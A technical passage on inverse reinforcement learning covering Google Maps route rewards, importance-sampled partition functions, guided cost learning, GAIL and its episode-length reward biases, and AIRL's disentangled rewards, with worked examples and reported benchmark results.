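Another option is to keep the reward linear and add products of features by hand. In Objectworld, the product ab replaces the hidden unit, and −a + 2ab gives the reward exactly. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this for payment fraud. One of its features is 1 when the payment system has just rejected a payment as risky and the fraudster switches cards while keeping the same device. The learned policy then generates synthetic fraud for training fraud detectors.

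He and colleagues measured the effect of these products on a production detector, using a score for how well it ranks fraudulent payments above legitimate ones. The synthetic data raised the score by 0.39 percentage points when the reward included the products and lowered it by 0.26 points when the reward left them out. In a 30-day live test, two detectors flagged the riskiest 2% of payments, and the share of all fraud that they caught this way rose by 3.2 and 2.8 points. These tests are only indirect evidence about the reward, since they measure how useful the generated payments are. But a linear reward keeps the feature-matching logic, and an analyst can see which combination of events raised a payment's score.

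### Planning on the world's roads

The largest test of IRL by planning is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024), which fitted rewards to a road network with 200 million states, compared with about 300,000 in the Pittsburgh taxi study. It trained on 110 million demonstrated routes. Each destination is a separate planning problem, so a plain version of the algorithm would sweep the network again for each trip.

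Google learned a reward instead of a policy because a policy would need separate action probabilities for every destination. The reward needs only one number per connection between road segments, which Google can compute in advance and pass to a fast route-finding program.

Four changes made the planning affordable:

- **Regional models.** They divided the world into regions, each with its own reward model, and trained the models in parallel.
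- **A smaller graph.** They merged any segment that had only one exit into the next one, and split junctions with unusually many exits so that the data took up less memory. Together these made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no effect on accuracy. Merging adds up the features of the joined segments, which is exact for a linear reward but only approximate for a network.
- **A better starting point.** The path model's backward pass starts with Z = 1 at the destination and 0 elsewhere, and each sweep carries information one segment further. Barnes and colleagues start instead from the exponentiated return of the best path from each segment, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds cheaply. This is never above the true Z and is much closer to it than 0 is. Training ran 16% faster.
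- **A limited horizon.** They run only H soft sweeps from that starting point. The resulting policy chooses softly for H steps and then follows the best path to the destination.

The horizon H sets how far ahead the model counts alternative routes, and it connects several older methods. H = 0 gives the planner used in maximum margin planning, H = 1 gives the action-based model, and unlimited H gives the path model. In the earlier label-bias example with three equal paths, if the two paths that share a first stretch separate after one step, the shared stretch gets a probability of 50% with H = 1 and two-thirds with H = 2.

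A horizon of ten steps gave the best accuracy and trained 70% faster than the path model. With a linear reward, the limited-horizon method matched 45.5% of driving routes exactly, against 45.2% for both the action-based model and the path model. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may also weigh all nearby options and approximate beyond that, but the gain in accuracy is too small to be strong evidence about human psychology.

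The form of the reward mattered more. The next table shows the share of routes that the limited-horizon method matched exactly in nine test cities, alongside a hand-tuned baseline.

| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Driving | Mopeds and scooters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
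| Separate reward for every connection | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Network plus separate rewards | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Barnes and colleagues report that their worldwide driving model matched 49.6% of routes, up from 42.8% for the hand-tuned baseline, a relative gain in accuracy of 15.9%. For two-wheelers, for which they had no worldwide data, the relative gain was 24.1%. The best model beat the next-best IRL method by only about 0.2 percentage points for each kind of vehicle, and they counted differences as significant at p-values up to 0.122, a much looser threshold than the usual 0.05.

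Nearly all of the 360 million parameters are separate rewards for individual connections, and these account for most of the improvement. Some of them correct errors in the map data. In Nottingham, for example, the data marked a popular route as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large bonus for that stretch. Such a correction helps drivers in Nottingham, but it does not reflect their general preferences and cannot transfer to another city. Models trained in one city usually did worse in another, by up to 9.1%.

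Even with these savings, the worldwide model took 1.4 GPU-years. In the model that allowed paths of unlimited length, training loss jumped suddenly when rewards were close to zero, where loops can make Z diverge. A finite horizon avoids this divergence because it sums only finitely many soft steps.

### Estimating Z from samples

Planning requires a list of states and a known result for every action. A robot arm's joint angles vary continuously, so its states can't be listed, and nobody has exact equations for what happens when a plate touches a rack. But the observer can run the robot, record what it does, and estimate the partition function from the recordings.

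Let r_θ(τ) be the total reward along trajectory τ, and let q(τ) be any distribution that the observer can sample from and that gives every trajectory some probability. Multiplying and dividing by q gives

Z(θ) = Σ exp(r_θ(τ)) = Σ q(τ) · exp(r_θ(τ)) / q(τ) = E_q[ exp(r_θ(τ)) / q(τ) ].

This is importance sampling. With M sampled trajectories and weights wⱼ = exp(r_θ(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ), the estimate of Z is the average weight. Putting it into the likelihood and differentiating gives

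∇L(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ ∇r_θ(τᵢ) − Σⱼ wⱼ ∇r_θ(τⱼ) / Σⱼ wⱼ,

where i runs over the N demonstrations and j over the samples. The weighted average of the samples takes the place of planning.

How well this works depends on the choice of q. In the earlier example with one motorway route and two local ones, the exponentiated rewards were 4.667, 1 and 1, so Z = 6.667. If q picks each route a third of the time, the weights are 14, 3 and 3. Ten samples then give an estimate of 5.2 if two of them are motorway trips, and 8.5 if five are. But if q picks the routes with the model's own probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15%, every weight is 6.667 and a single sample gives Z exactly.

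The ideal q is therefore the model's own distribution, exp(r_θ(τ)) / Z, which the observer can't compute without Z. A poor substitute can fail badly on long tasks. If success requires the right choice between two actions at each of 20 steps, a q that picks actions at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, so a few hundred samples would almost certainly miss the trajectories that contribute most to Z.

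### A fixed sampler: relative entropy IRL

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used importance sampling with a linear reward and a sampling policy that never changes. They choose the distribution P over trajectories by the same Kullback–Leibler argument as Snoswell and colleagues, but they measure closeness to the distribution Q produced by some baseline policy, and match the demonstrator's features only to within a tolerance. The solution is

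P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ).

The unknown dynamics then cancel:

1. Write Q(τ) = D(τ) U(τ), where D is the probability of everything the environment does along τ and U is the probability of the baseline policy's actions.
2. Collect samples by running some policy π. Each trajectory occurs with probability D(τ) π(τ), where π(τ) is the product of that policy's action probabilities.
3. The importance weight is D(τ) U(τ) exp(θ·φ(τ)) / (D(τ) π(τ)), which equals (U(τ)/π(τ)) exp(θ·φ(τ)).

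Because the observer knows U and π, computing the weights requires no model of the environment. If the baseline policy also collects the samples, each weight is exp(θ·φ(τ)).

Like the path model, the method is risk-seeking in random environments, because it too gives lucky outcomes extra weight.

Boularias and colleagues tested the method on a 50-by-50 grid where 30% of moves went astray. With ten demonstrations and only ten random trajectories, it learned a reward close to the true one. A maximum-entropy method that first estimated the transition probabilities from random trajectories never found the reward at the goal, because its estimates were too poor. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, both methods came close to the demonstrator's performance, although the maximum-entropy method was given the states that could follow each action and had to estimate only how often actions succeeded.

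### An adaptive sampler: guided cost learning

Random behaviour almost never puts a peg into a hole, so a fixed random sampler has little to offer on such tasks. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, improve the sampler while they learn the reward. They write the method in terms of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. In terms of rewards, it runs as follows:

1. Start with a controller that either acts randomly or roughly tracks the average demonstration.
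2. Run it a few times and add the trajectories to a pool of all samples so far.
3. Use the demonstrations and the pool to take gradient steps on the reward network.
4. Improve the controller a little under the new reward, and return to step 2.

Earlier methods solved a whole planning problem for each change to the reward. Here the reward changes inside a single run of reinforcement learning, and the result is both a reward and a working controller. (This back-and-forth closely resembles the training of a generative adversarial network.)

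Step 4 maximises expected reward plus entropy. If p(τ) = exp(r_θ(τ)) / Z is the model's distribution, then log p(τ) = r_θ(τ) − log Z, and substituting this into the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives

E_q[ r_θ(τ) ] + H(q) = log Z − D(q‖p).

Z does not depend on q, so improving the controller is the same as moving q towards p, the ideal sampler. q does not have to match p exactly, because the importance weights correct for the remaining difference. Finn and colleagues fit linear models of the dynamics to the latest samples and limit how much the controller can change in one round. This limit also keeps the controller from being optimized too far for a poor early reward.

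The pool contains samples from many successive controllers, so for the q in each weight, Finn and colleagues use the trajectory's average density under all of them. Suppose two controllers contributed equally, and a trajectory sampled from the first has density 0.001 under that controller and 0.5 under the second. Dividing by 0.001 would multiply the trajectory's weight by 1,000, and this one sample could dominate the estimate. Dividing by the average, 0.2505, multiplies it by about 4.

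Finn and colleagues also add the demonstrations to the samples used to estimate Z, so that raising the demonstrations' rewards also raises the estimate. If Z is estimated only from other trajectories, the network can keep raising those rewards while the estimate stays the same, and the estimated likelihood grows without limit. They saw this happen often with small batches. Weighting the demonstrations requires their probability density, which is unknown, so the method fits a single Gaussian distribution to them.

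A simple simulation of a moving point mass, where the true distribution was known, supports these choices. The learned distribution's divergence from the true one, summed over 100 time steps, was 231 with the true densities of the demonstrations and 273 with the fitted Gaussian. Dropping the importance weights gave about the right average path but far too much variation, and dropping the entropy term gave no variation at all.

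Gleave and Toyer point out that the method rests on the path model, so it is well founded only when actions have predictable results.

### Two penalties on the learned reward

A network with thousands of weights and a few dozen demonstrations can find rewards that fit well and make little sense elsewhere. Finn and colleagues therefore add two penalties. One discourages sudden changes in the slope of the reward along a trajectory with states x₁, x₂, and so on:

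Σₜ [ (r(xₜ₊₁) − r(xₜ)) − (r(xₜ) − r(xₜ₋₁)) ]².

Rewards of −10, −8 and −6 incur no penalty because they rise by 2 each time, while −10, −6 and −6 incur a penalty of 16. A smooth reward is easier for a controller to optimize.

The other penalty applies only to demonstrations and suits tasks with a goal, where a competent person gets steadily closer:

Σₜ [ max(0, r(xₜ₋₁) − r(xₜ) − 1) ]².

Finn and colleagues intend it to make the reward rise at every step, although the formula tolerates a fall of up to one unit.

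They tested both penalties on two simulated tasks, each with two ways of starting the sampler. The smoothness penalty helped in all four cases, and the penalty on falling rewards helped in three. Without the smoothness penalty, the robot failed to insert a peg into a hole. Both penalties build in assumptions about the task, and the one on falling rewards would be a poor fit for a demonstrator who has to back away from the goal before reaching it.

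### Pegs, plates and almonds

In simulation, Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL and another fixed-sampler method, both extended to neural-network rewards. The tasks were steering around obstacles, reaching with a three-jointed arm, and pushing a peg into a hole 10 cm deep with a seven-jointed arm. Guided cost learning generally handled harder tasks than the other two. Giving the fixed samplers more trajectories usually didn't help, because the extra ones came from the same unhelpful distribution.

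They then taught a real robot, a PR2, two tasks by guiding its arm through 20 to 30 demonstrations of each. In the first, it had to place a plate gently into a slot of a dish rack. With a reward that the researchers had written by hand, the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. In the second, it had to pour almonds from one cup into another, whose position it could work out only from camera images. The score was the share of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup.

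| Task and form of reward | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, its own controller | Guided cost learning, new controller trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, simple quadratic function of the state | 0% | 0% | – |

Guided cost learning needed 90 sampled trajectories for the plate, and 75 and 130 for two positions of the cup. Relative entropy IRL had 100 for the plate and 150 for each cup position, so a shortage of samples does not explain its failure. The bottom row shows that pouring also required a flexible reward. But flexibility helped only up to a point. Finn and colleagues tried to learn a reward directly from camera pixels and found the problem too poorly determined to solve.

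The controller that learned alongside the reward, with the cup already in its new position, poured 84.7% of the almonds into the cup, while a new controller trained on only the finished reward poured in 34%. This gap is the most important result for IRL. Finn and colleagues explain that on complex tasks the learned reward tends to be accurate only near the trajectories used to learn it, and they suggest keeping the controller and discarding the reward. That is sensible if the goal is only to perform the task, but it gives up the main reason for inferring a reward, which is to reuse it in new situations.

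## Training a classifier in place of computing the partition function

Guided cost learning estimates the partition function Z from samples, and a poor sampler makes the estimate unreliable. Another way to learn a reward is to train a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's. This idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*.

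A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as images of faces, and the discriminator estimates the probability D(x) that a sample x is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to classify samples correctly and adjusting the generator to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real. Suppose real and generated samples are equally common and have densities p(x) and q(x). The best discriminator then maximises p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)) for every x, and setting the derivative to zero gives

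D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

If the generator reproduces the data exactly, D(x) is 1/2 everywhere and the discriminator can only guess.

In the earlier example, drivers take the motorway on 70% of trips and each of two local routes on 15%. If a learner takes each route a third of the time, the best discriminator outputs 0.7/(0.7 + 0.333) = 0.68 for a motorway trip and 0.31 for a local one.

### Maximum-entropy IRL as a GAN

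Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that one form of discriminator turns GAN training into maximum-entropy IRL. The generator is the learner's policy, and its samples are whole trajectories. Let π(τ) be the product of the policy's action probabilities along τ, which is the probability of τ in a deterministic environment. The learner can compute π(τ), so only the demonstrator's distribution p(τ) is unknown. Replacing p(τ) with the path model gives

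D(τ) = exp(f(τ)) / (exp(f(τ)) + π(τ)), with f(τ) = r_θ(τ) − log Z.

Here Z is simply one more number for training to adjust. The discriminator maximises E_p[log D(τ)] + E_π[log(1 − D(τ))], where the averages are over the demonstrator's and the learner's trajectories. The equivalence follows in three steps:

1. Setting the derivative with respect to log Z to zero gives E_p[D] + E_π[D] = 1. Inserting the formula for D and solving for Z gives the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function from an equal mix of demonstrations and samples. The model's own probability exp(r_θ(τ))/Z takes the place of the demonstrations' unknown density, for which guided cost learning fitted a Gaussian.
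2. The gradient with respect to θ is E_p[∇r_θ] − (E_p[D ∇r_θ] + E_π[D ∇r_θ]). By step 1, the values of D in the bracket act as weights that sum to one. The bracket is therefore the importance-weighted average that guided cost learning subtracts.
3. Let the policy maximise log D(τ) − log(1 − D(τ)), which equals r_θ(τ) − log π(τ) − log Z. Its average over the policy's trajectories is expected reward plus entropy, minus a constant. This is the objective that guided cost learning uses to improve its sampler.

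Training the classifier therefore estimates Z using samples from the policy. In the example, the odds D/(1 − D) equal p/π, and multiplying them by π recovers 0.7 for the motorway and 0.15 for each local route. The difference in f between the motorway and a local route is log 0.7 − log 0.15 = 1.54, the same motorway weight as before. Once the learner also chooses the routes with probabilities 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, D is 1/2 for every route, but f stays the same because π enters the formula separately. Finn and colleagues suggest that this independence from the policy may make training more stable.

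The paper that proposed classifying whole trajectories included no experiments. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) tested the method with 50 demonstrations per task. On a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the demonstrator 100%, it scored 83% on balancing a pendulum, 35% on a four-legged robot and 1% on a swimming robot. A method that classifies single state-action pairs scored 90%, 89% and 99% on the same tasks.

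Training the discriminator on whole trajectories works badly because its log-odds, f(τ) − log π(τ), add up contributions from every step. If these vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, their sum over 100 steps has a standard deviation of 5, and an increase of 5 multiplies the odds by about 150. The discriminator then classifies most trajectories with near certainty. Those it classifies correctly contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the gradient estimate depends on a few others and has high variance. Each trajectory also supplies only one labelled example, and Fu and colleagues found that the discriminator easily overfits.

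### From inferring a reward to matching occupancy measures

The more successful method in that test was generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon derived by asking what policy results from running IRL and then reinforcement learning on the inferred reward. They allow any reward r(s, a) but subtract a convex penalty ψ(r) to limit overfitting. IRL then maximises

Σ ρ_D(s, a) r(s, a) − max_π [ Σ ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a) + H(π) ] − ψ(r),

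where ρ_D and ρ_π are the occupancy measures of the demonstrator and the learner, and H is the causal entropy. Without ψ, this is the likelihood of the causal model. The derivation continues as follows:

1. Subtracting a maximum over π is the same as taking a minimum, so the problem is to maximise over r the minimum over π of Σ (ρ_D − ρ_π) r − H(π) − ψ(r).
2. This expression is concave in r. It is also convex in ρ_π, because causal entropy is a concave function of the occupancy measure. The minimum and maximum can therefore change places without changing the solution.
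3. For a fixed policy, maximising over r gives ψ*(ρ_D − ρ_π), where ψ*(x) is the largest value of Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) − ψ(r) over all rewards. The policy therefore minimises ψ*(ρ_D − ρ_π) − H(π).

So IRL followed by reinforcement learning matches occupancy measures, and ψ determines how to measure a mismatch. A constant ψ requires an exact match. That is useless with a few recorded trajectories, because the learner would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from them. If ψ rules out everything except linear rewards with weights of length at most 1, the mismatch is the distance between feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. GAIL instead uses

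ψ(r) = Σ ρ_D(s, a) [ r(s, a) − log(1 − exp(−r(s, a))) ]

for positive rewards, and an infinite penalty otherwise. Substituting this into step 3 leaves the maximum of Σ [ρ_D log(1 − exp(−r)) − ρ_π r]. If we now define D = 1 − exp(−r), so that r = −log(1 − D), the expression becomes

Σ [ρ_D(s, a) log D(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a) log(1 − D(s, a))],

which is the objective of a classifier that separates the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's. Apart from a constant, its maximum is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This adds the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two occupancy measures from their average. It is zero only when they agree, and it stays finite when the learner visits pairs that the demonstrations lack.

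### The training loop and the control tasks

GAIL needs no list of states and no transition probabilities. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator, raising D on the demonstrator's pairs and lowering it on the learner's.
3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)), and improve the policy with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in one step.

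Ho and Ermon tested this on nine simulated control tasks. Their demonstrators were policies trained on each task's true reward, and each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The table covers five robots that must move forwards, scored on the same scale from random to demonstrator. Each cell shows the result with the fewest demonstrations, then with the most.

| Robot | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
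|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4, 25 | 1%, 95% | 100%, 93% | 101%, 100% |
| HalfCheetah | 4, 25 | −4%, 84% | 21%, 17% | 101%, 108% |
| Walker | 4, 25 | 0%, 24% | 54%, 65% | 73%, 102% |
| Ant | 4, 25 | 39%, 77% | −46%, −118% | 76%, 98% |
| Humanoid | 80, 240 | 13%, 59% | 53%, 54% | 107%, 108% |

Behavioural cloning did better than GAIL on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm moves to a target. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11.0 and GAIL scored −67.2, which was worse than the random policy's −43.2. A small entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −32.4. Ho and Ermon gave entropy no weight on the other eight tasks, so the results in the table are evidence for matching occupancy measures and not for maximising entropy.

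The set-up also put behavioral cloning at a disadvantage. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) explain in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the usual test keeps only every twentieth time step of each demonstration to make imitation harder. With full trajectories, cloning is competitive with GAIL.

### A policy without a reward

GAIL is derived from IRL but produces only a policy. If the learner matches the demonstrator exactly, D is 0.5 for every state-action pair, and the reward −log(1 − D) is log 2, or about 0.69, everywhere. In episodes of fixed length, every policy is optimal under that reward. The penalty ψ is also lowest when every pair the demonstrator visits has this reward.

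Stopping training earlier doesn't help much, because the discriminator's output depends on the learner as well as the demonstrator. Suppose the learner in the motorway example overshoots, taking the motorway on 90% of trips and each local route on 5%. D is then 0.44 for the motorway and 0.75 for a local route, which gives rewards of 0.58 and 1.39. These rewards push the learner back towards 70%, but someone who read them as preferences would conclude that the drivers prefer local roads.

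Finn and colleagues trace the problem to GAIL's unrestricted discriminator, which does not include the policy's probabilities as a separate term. Fu and colleagues introduced adversarial IRL (AIRL), which restores that term for single state-action pairs.

### Unstable training and costly interaction

The learner can also overcorrect, so that its policy swings back and forth around the demonstrator's behaviour. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that a GAN converges if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and small updates can change the generator's distribution freely. Neural networks do not meet these conditions. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the standard convergence results for minimax problems therefore do not apply, and that training can cycle or collapse onto a few kinds of sample. An imitator that collapsed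 might learn only one of a demonstrator's several routes.

A discriminator that is too accurate can also make the rewards hard to tell apart. Early in training, the learner's behaviour is clumsy and easy to recognise, so D might be 0.01 for one action and 0.001 for another. The rewards −log(1 − D) are then about 0.01 and 0.001, which barely differ. Using log D instead gives −4.6 and −6.9, a much larger gap. Goodfellow and colleagues recommend the equivalent change for GANs.

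Another remedy is to regularise the discriminator, for example with a gradient penalty, which discourages sharp changes in its output. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared seven such schemes. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of the network can amplify differences, worked best overall. Dropout and weight decay, both standard in supervised learning, were nearly as good. On the four easiest robots, training went very well without a regulariser.

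GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, the learner generated 25 million state-action pairs for each of the first four robots in the table and 75 million for the humanoid. They note that this is comparable to what TRPO needs to learn a task from its true reward. Collecting that much data is feasible in a simulator but rarely on a real robot.

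Kostrikov and colleagues reduced interaction with the environment by a factor of about 10 by storing all past experience and reusing it to train both the policy and the discriminator. The discriminator then compares the demonstrator with a mixture of all past policies, and in principle importance weights should correct for this. They omitted the weights, which are hard to estimate, and found that the method still worked well.

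Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up learning considerably, but Orsini and colleagues found very little benefit in most environments. The discriminator and the network that estimates future rewards both start with random weights, and training against them quickly spoils the cloned policy.

### Rewards for ending or prolonging an episode

The choice between −log(1 − D) and log D also biases the learner toward longer or shorter episodes, because most implementations give a reward of zero once an episode ends. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so the learner gains by prolonging the episode, whatever it does, while log D is always negative, so the learner gains by ending the episode quickly, for instance by falling over.

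Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with three states: 1, 2 and a goal. The demonstrator goes from 1 to 2 and then to the goal, while the learner goes back from 2 to 1 once before finishing. The best discriminator outputs 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for the move back, so the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the direct route has a return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The detour has a return of 2.44 because it collects the reward for moving from 1 to 2 twice, even though the discriminator classifies the backward move perfectly.

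The same bias helps on Hopper, where an episode ends when the robot falls. When Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 and used no demonstrations, the learner still reached about a third of the demonstrator's score, which was better than behavioural cloning. This weakens the evidence from Ho and Ermon's table, since longer episodes also go with better performance for Walker, Ant and Humanoid. The bias can't explain GAIL's success on HalfCheetah, whose episodes all have the same length.

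The reward log D − log(1 − D) can be positive or negative, but it can still lead the learner to end episodes early. Most rewards are negative early in training because the discriminator easily identifies the learner's actions.

Kostrikov and colleagues continue every episode in an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves, and let the discriminator learn a reward for that state too. Suppose the absorbing state earns 0.69 per step in the three-state example and the other rewards stay the same. The direct route is then worth 69.7 in total and the detour 69.0, so the learner no longer gains by delaying. Kostrikov and colleagues also ran tests on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block, using 600 human demonstrations. With −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state, the arm failed completely, while their full method learned quickly. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms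 on episodes of fixed length, which avoids the issue.

### What large comparisons found

Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, varying over 50 design choices. In tasks with variable episode lengths, the reward −log(1 − D) did much better than the others, but this advantage disappeared when they added an absorbing state. They conclude that the reward's bias, rather than imitation, had driven much of the learning. Rescaling the networks' inputs often mattered more than the choice of reward or reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it could help or hurt depending on the task.

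The best choices also depended on who gave the demonstrations. The reward log D − log(1 − D) worked best with demonstrations from trained agents, while −log(1 − D) and smaller, more strongly regularised discriminators were better with human demonstrations. The human data came from only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, so these recommendations may not generalise. But the difference is a good reason to doubt results that rest only on artificial demonstrators, including those in Ho and Ermon's table. Orsini and colleagues also compared settings by their true reward, which someone who needs to learn from demonstrations usually doesn't have.

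*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) compared several methods on four simulated robots, giving each method the same amount of tuning. GAIL scored 13 on Hopper and −863 on HalfCheetah, while behavioural cloning scored 1,006 and 509. GAIL beat cloning only on Walker, by a small margin. The best method overall replaced the trained discriminator with a fixed measure of similarity to the demonstrations, though it needed over 10 GB of memory. Arulkumaran and Lillrank advise trying non-adversarial methods first.

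Their results may understate what GAIL can do. They used the reward log D − log(1 − D) without absorbing states, which could explain why the Hopper did so badly. Their reinforcement-learning algorithm was also weak. On Walker it scored 536 even when trained on the true reward, while the demonstrations averaged 1,107. Orsini and colleagues used absorbing states, more efficient reinforcement learning and far more tuning, and got close to the demonstrator's performance on the same kinds of robot.

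## A classifier built to yield a transferable reward

Classifying whole trajectories makes training unstable, and GAIL's classifier of single state-action pairs leaves no usable reward behind. Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to avoid both problems. Its discriminator judges one state-action pair at a time but keeps the learner's own action probability as a separate term:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

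The function f is a neural network, and the learner supplies π(a | s) from its current policy.

### From the discriminator to the soft advantage

Suppose the discriminator sees equally many pairs from the demonstrator and the learner.

1. The best discriminator has odds D/(1 − D) equal to ρ_D(s, a)/ρ_π(s, a), the ratio of the two occupancy measures.
2. By the formula above, the same odds equal exp(f(s, a))/π(a | s). So exp(f(s, a)) = π(a | s) ρ_D(s, a)/ρ_π(s, a).
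3. Each occupancy measure is the visits to the state, ρ(s), times the action probability. The learner's π cancels, which leaves f(s, a) = log π_D(a | s) + log(ρ_D(s)/ρ_π(s)).
4. Once the learner visits every state as often as the demonstrator does, the last term is zero. Then f(s, a) = log π_D(a | s), which is the demonstrator's soft advantage.

With the best discriminator, f therefore compares actions within a state correctly even before the learner matches the expert. Comparisons between states take longer to become correct. If the learner visits a state ten times as often as the expert does, f is too low by log 10, or about 2.3, for every action in that state.

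As in the trajectory-level version, the policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f(s, a) − log π(a | s), so the policy learns by soft reinforcement learning with f as its reward. Fu and colleagues also show that the discriminator's gradient matches the gradient of the maximum-causal-entropy likelihood once the policy is optimal for f. Gleave and Toyer prove a version of this result for undiscounted, deterministic environments, assuming that f is already the soft advantage of some reward. This assumption is not guaranteed to hold during training, so they treat the result as intuition for why AIRL often works rather than a proof that it converges.

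### Why an advantage makes a poor reward

In Cao and colleagues' family of rewards, the soft advantage log π_D(a | s) is the one that encodes only the demonstrator's policy. An agent that trains on it repeats the demonstrator's action probabilities, even if the actions now lead to different states.

Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states, which we can picture as a hall and two rooms, A and B. From the hall, action a leads to room A and action b leads to room B. Both rooms lead only back to the hall. Each step in room A earns a reward of 1, each step in room B earns −1, and each step in the hall earns 0. With γ = 0.9, a soft demonstrator in the hall chooses action a 86% of the time. The advantages are −0.15 for a, −1.95 for b, and 0 for returning to the hall.

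Suppose we swap the doors, so that a leads to room B and b leads to room A. An agent that trains on the true reward switches to b and still reaches room A 86% of the time. An agent that trains on the advantages keeps choosing a, and its average reward per room visited is −0.72 instead of +0.72.

### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of transition probabilities in a given class. They prove two theorems for true rewards that depend only on the state.

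The first theorem requires the environment to be decomposable, which means that all its states are linked. Two states are linked if some state, possibly one of the two, can lead to either of them in one step. If state 1 is linked to state 2 and state 2 to state 3, then states 1 and 3 are also linked. In a decomposable environment, any state-only reward that reproduces the demonstrator's soft policy is disentangled with respect to all possible dynamics. Conversely, by the second theorem, a reward that is disentangled with respect to all dynamics must depend only on the state.

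When each action has one certain result, the proof of the first theorem is short:

1. Two rewards with the same soft policy differ by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the state that the action leads to.
2. If both rewards depend only on s, this difference can't change with the action. So Φ has the same value in every state that the agent can reach from s in one step.
3. The links extend this equality to all states. Φ is therefore constant, and so is the difference between the rewards.

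The three rooms don't meet the condition because, although rooms A and B are linked through the hall, no room leads both to the hall and to another room. As in the earlier two-room environment, we can therefore add 5 to the hall's reward and subtract 5/0.9 (about 5.56) from the rewards of rooms A and B without changing the demonstrator's policy. This altered reward depends only on the state, but it still fails in a new building where the agent can stay in place. The best policy there under the true reward is to settle in room A, but an agent trained on the altered reward would learn to stay in the hall forever.

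If the demonstrator can also stay in the hall, all three states are linked and this ambiguity disappears. Gleave and Toyer point out that a grid where every move leads to an adjacent cell also fails the condition until we add an action for staying put.

### Separating the reward from the value function

A state-only f can't represent the advantage, which differs between actions. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two learned functions of the state:

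f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

In a deterministic environment with a state-only reward, the soft advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form. In the three rooms, setting g to the true rewards and h to the soft values (5.54 for the hall, 5.99 for room A and 3.99 for room B) reproduces the advantages. For action a, this gives 0 + 0.9 × 5.99 − 5.54 = −0.15. If the environment is also decomposable, the solution is unique up to adding a constant c to h and (1 − γ)c to g, so g recovers the reward and h recovers the value function, each up to a constant.

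The full algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its transitions (s, a, s′).
2. Train g and h together, by logistic regression, to tell the demonstrator's transitions from the learner's.
3. Compute the reward log D − log(1 − D) for the learner's transitions and improve the policy with any reinforcement-learning algorithm.

After training, the observer keeps g and discards h. Fu and colleagues found that the final reward can be hard to optimise from scratch, because it fits the latest policy's behaviour and loses the signal it gave earlier policies. Guided cost learning had the same problem in its almond-pouring task. To reduce the problem, Fu and colleagues train the discriminator on samples from the last 20 rounds. In the robot experiments, they also make g linear and use a neural network only for h, which limits how much g can overfit.

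### Random environments, a maze and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states, 4 actions and a reward in only one state. With a state-only g, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. With a reward that could also depend on the action, it recovered a shaped advantage. They then drew new transition probabilities and trained new policies on each learned reward. Policies trained on the state-only reward performed optimally, while those trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than random, as expected of a reward that repeats the old action probabilities.

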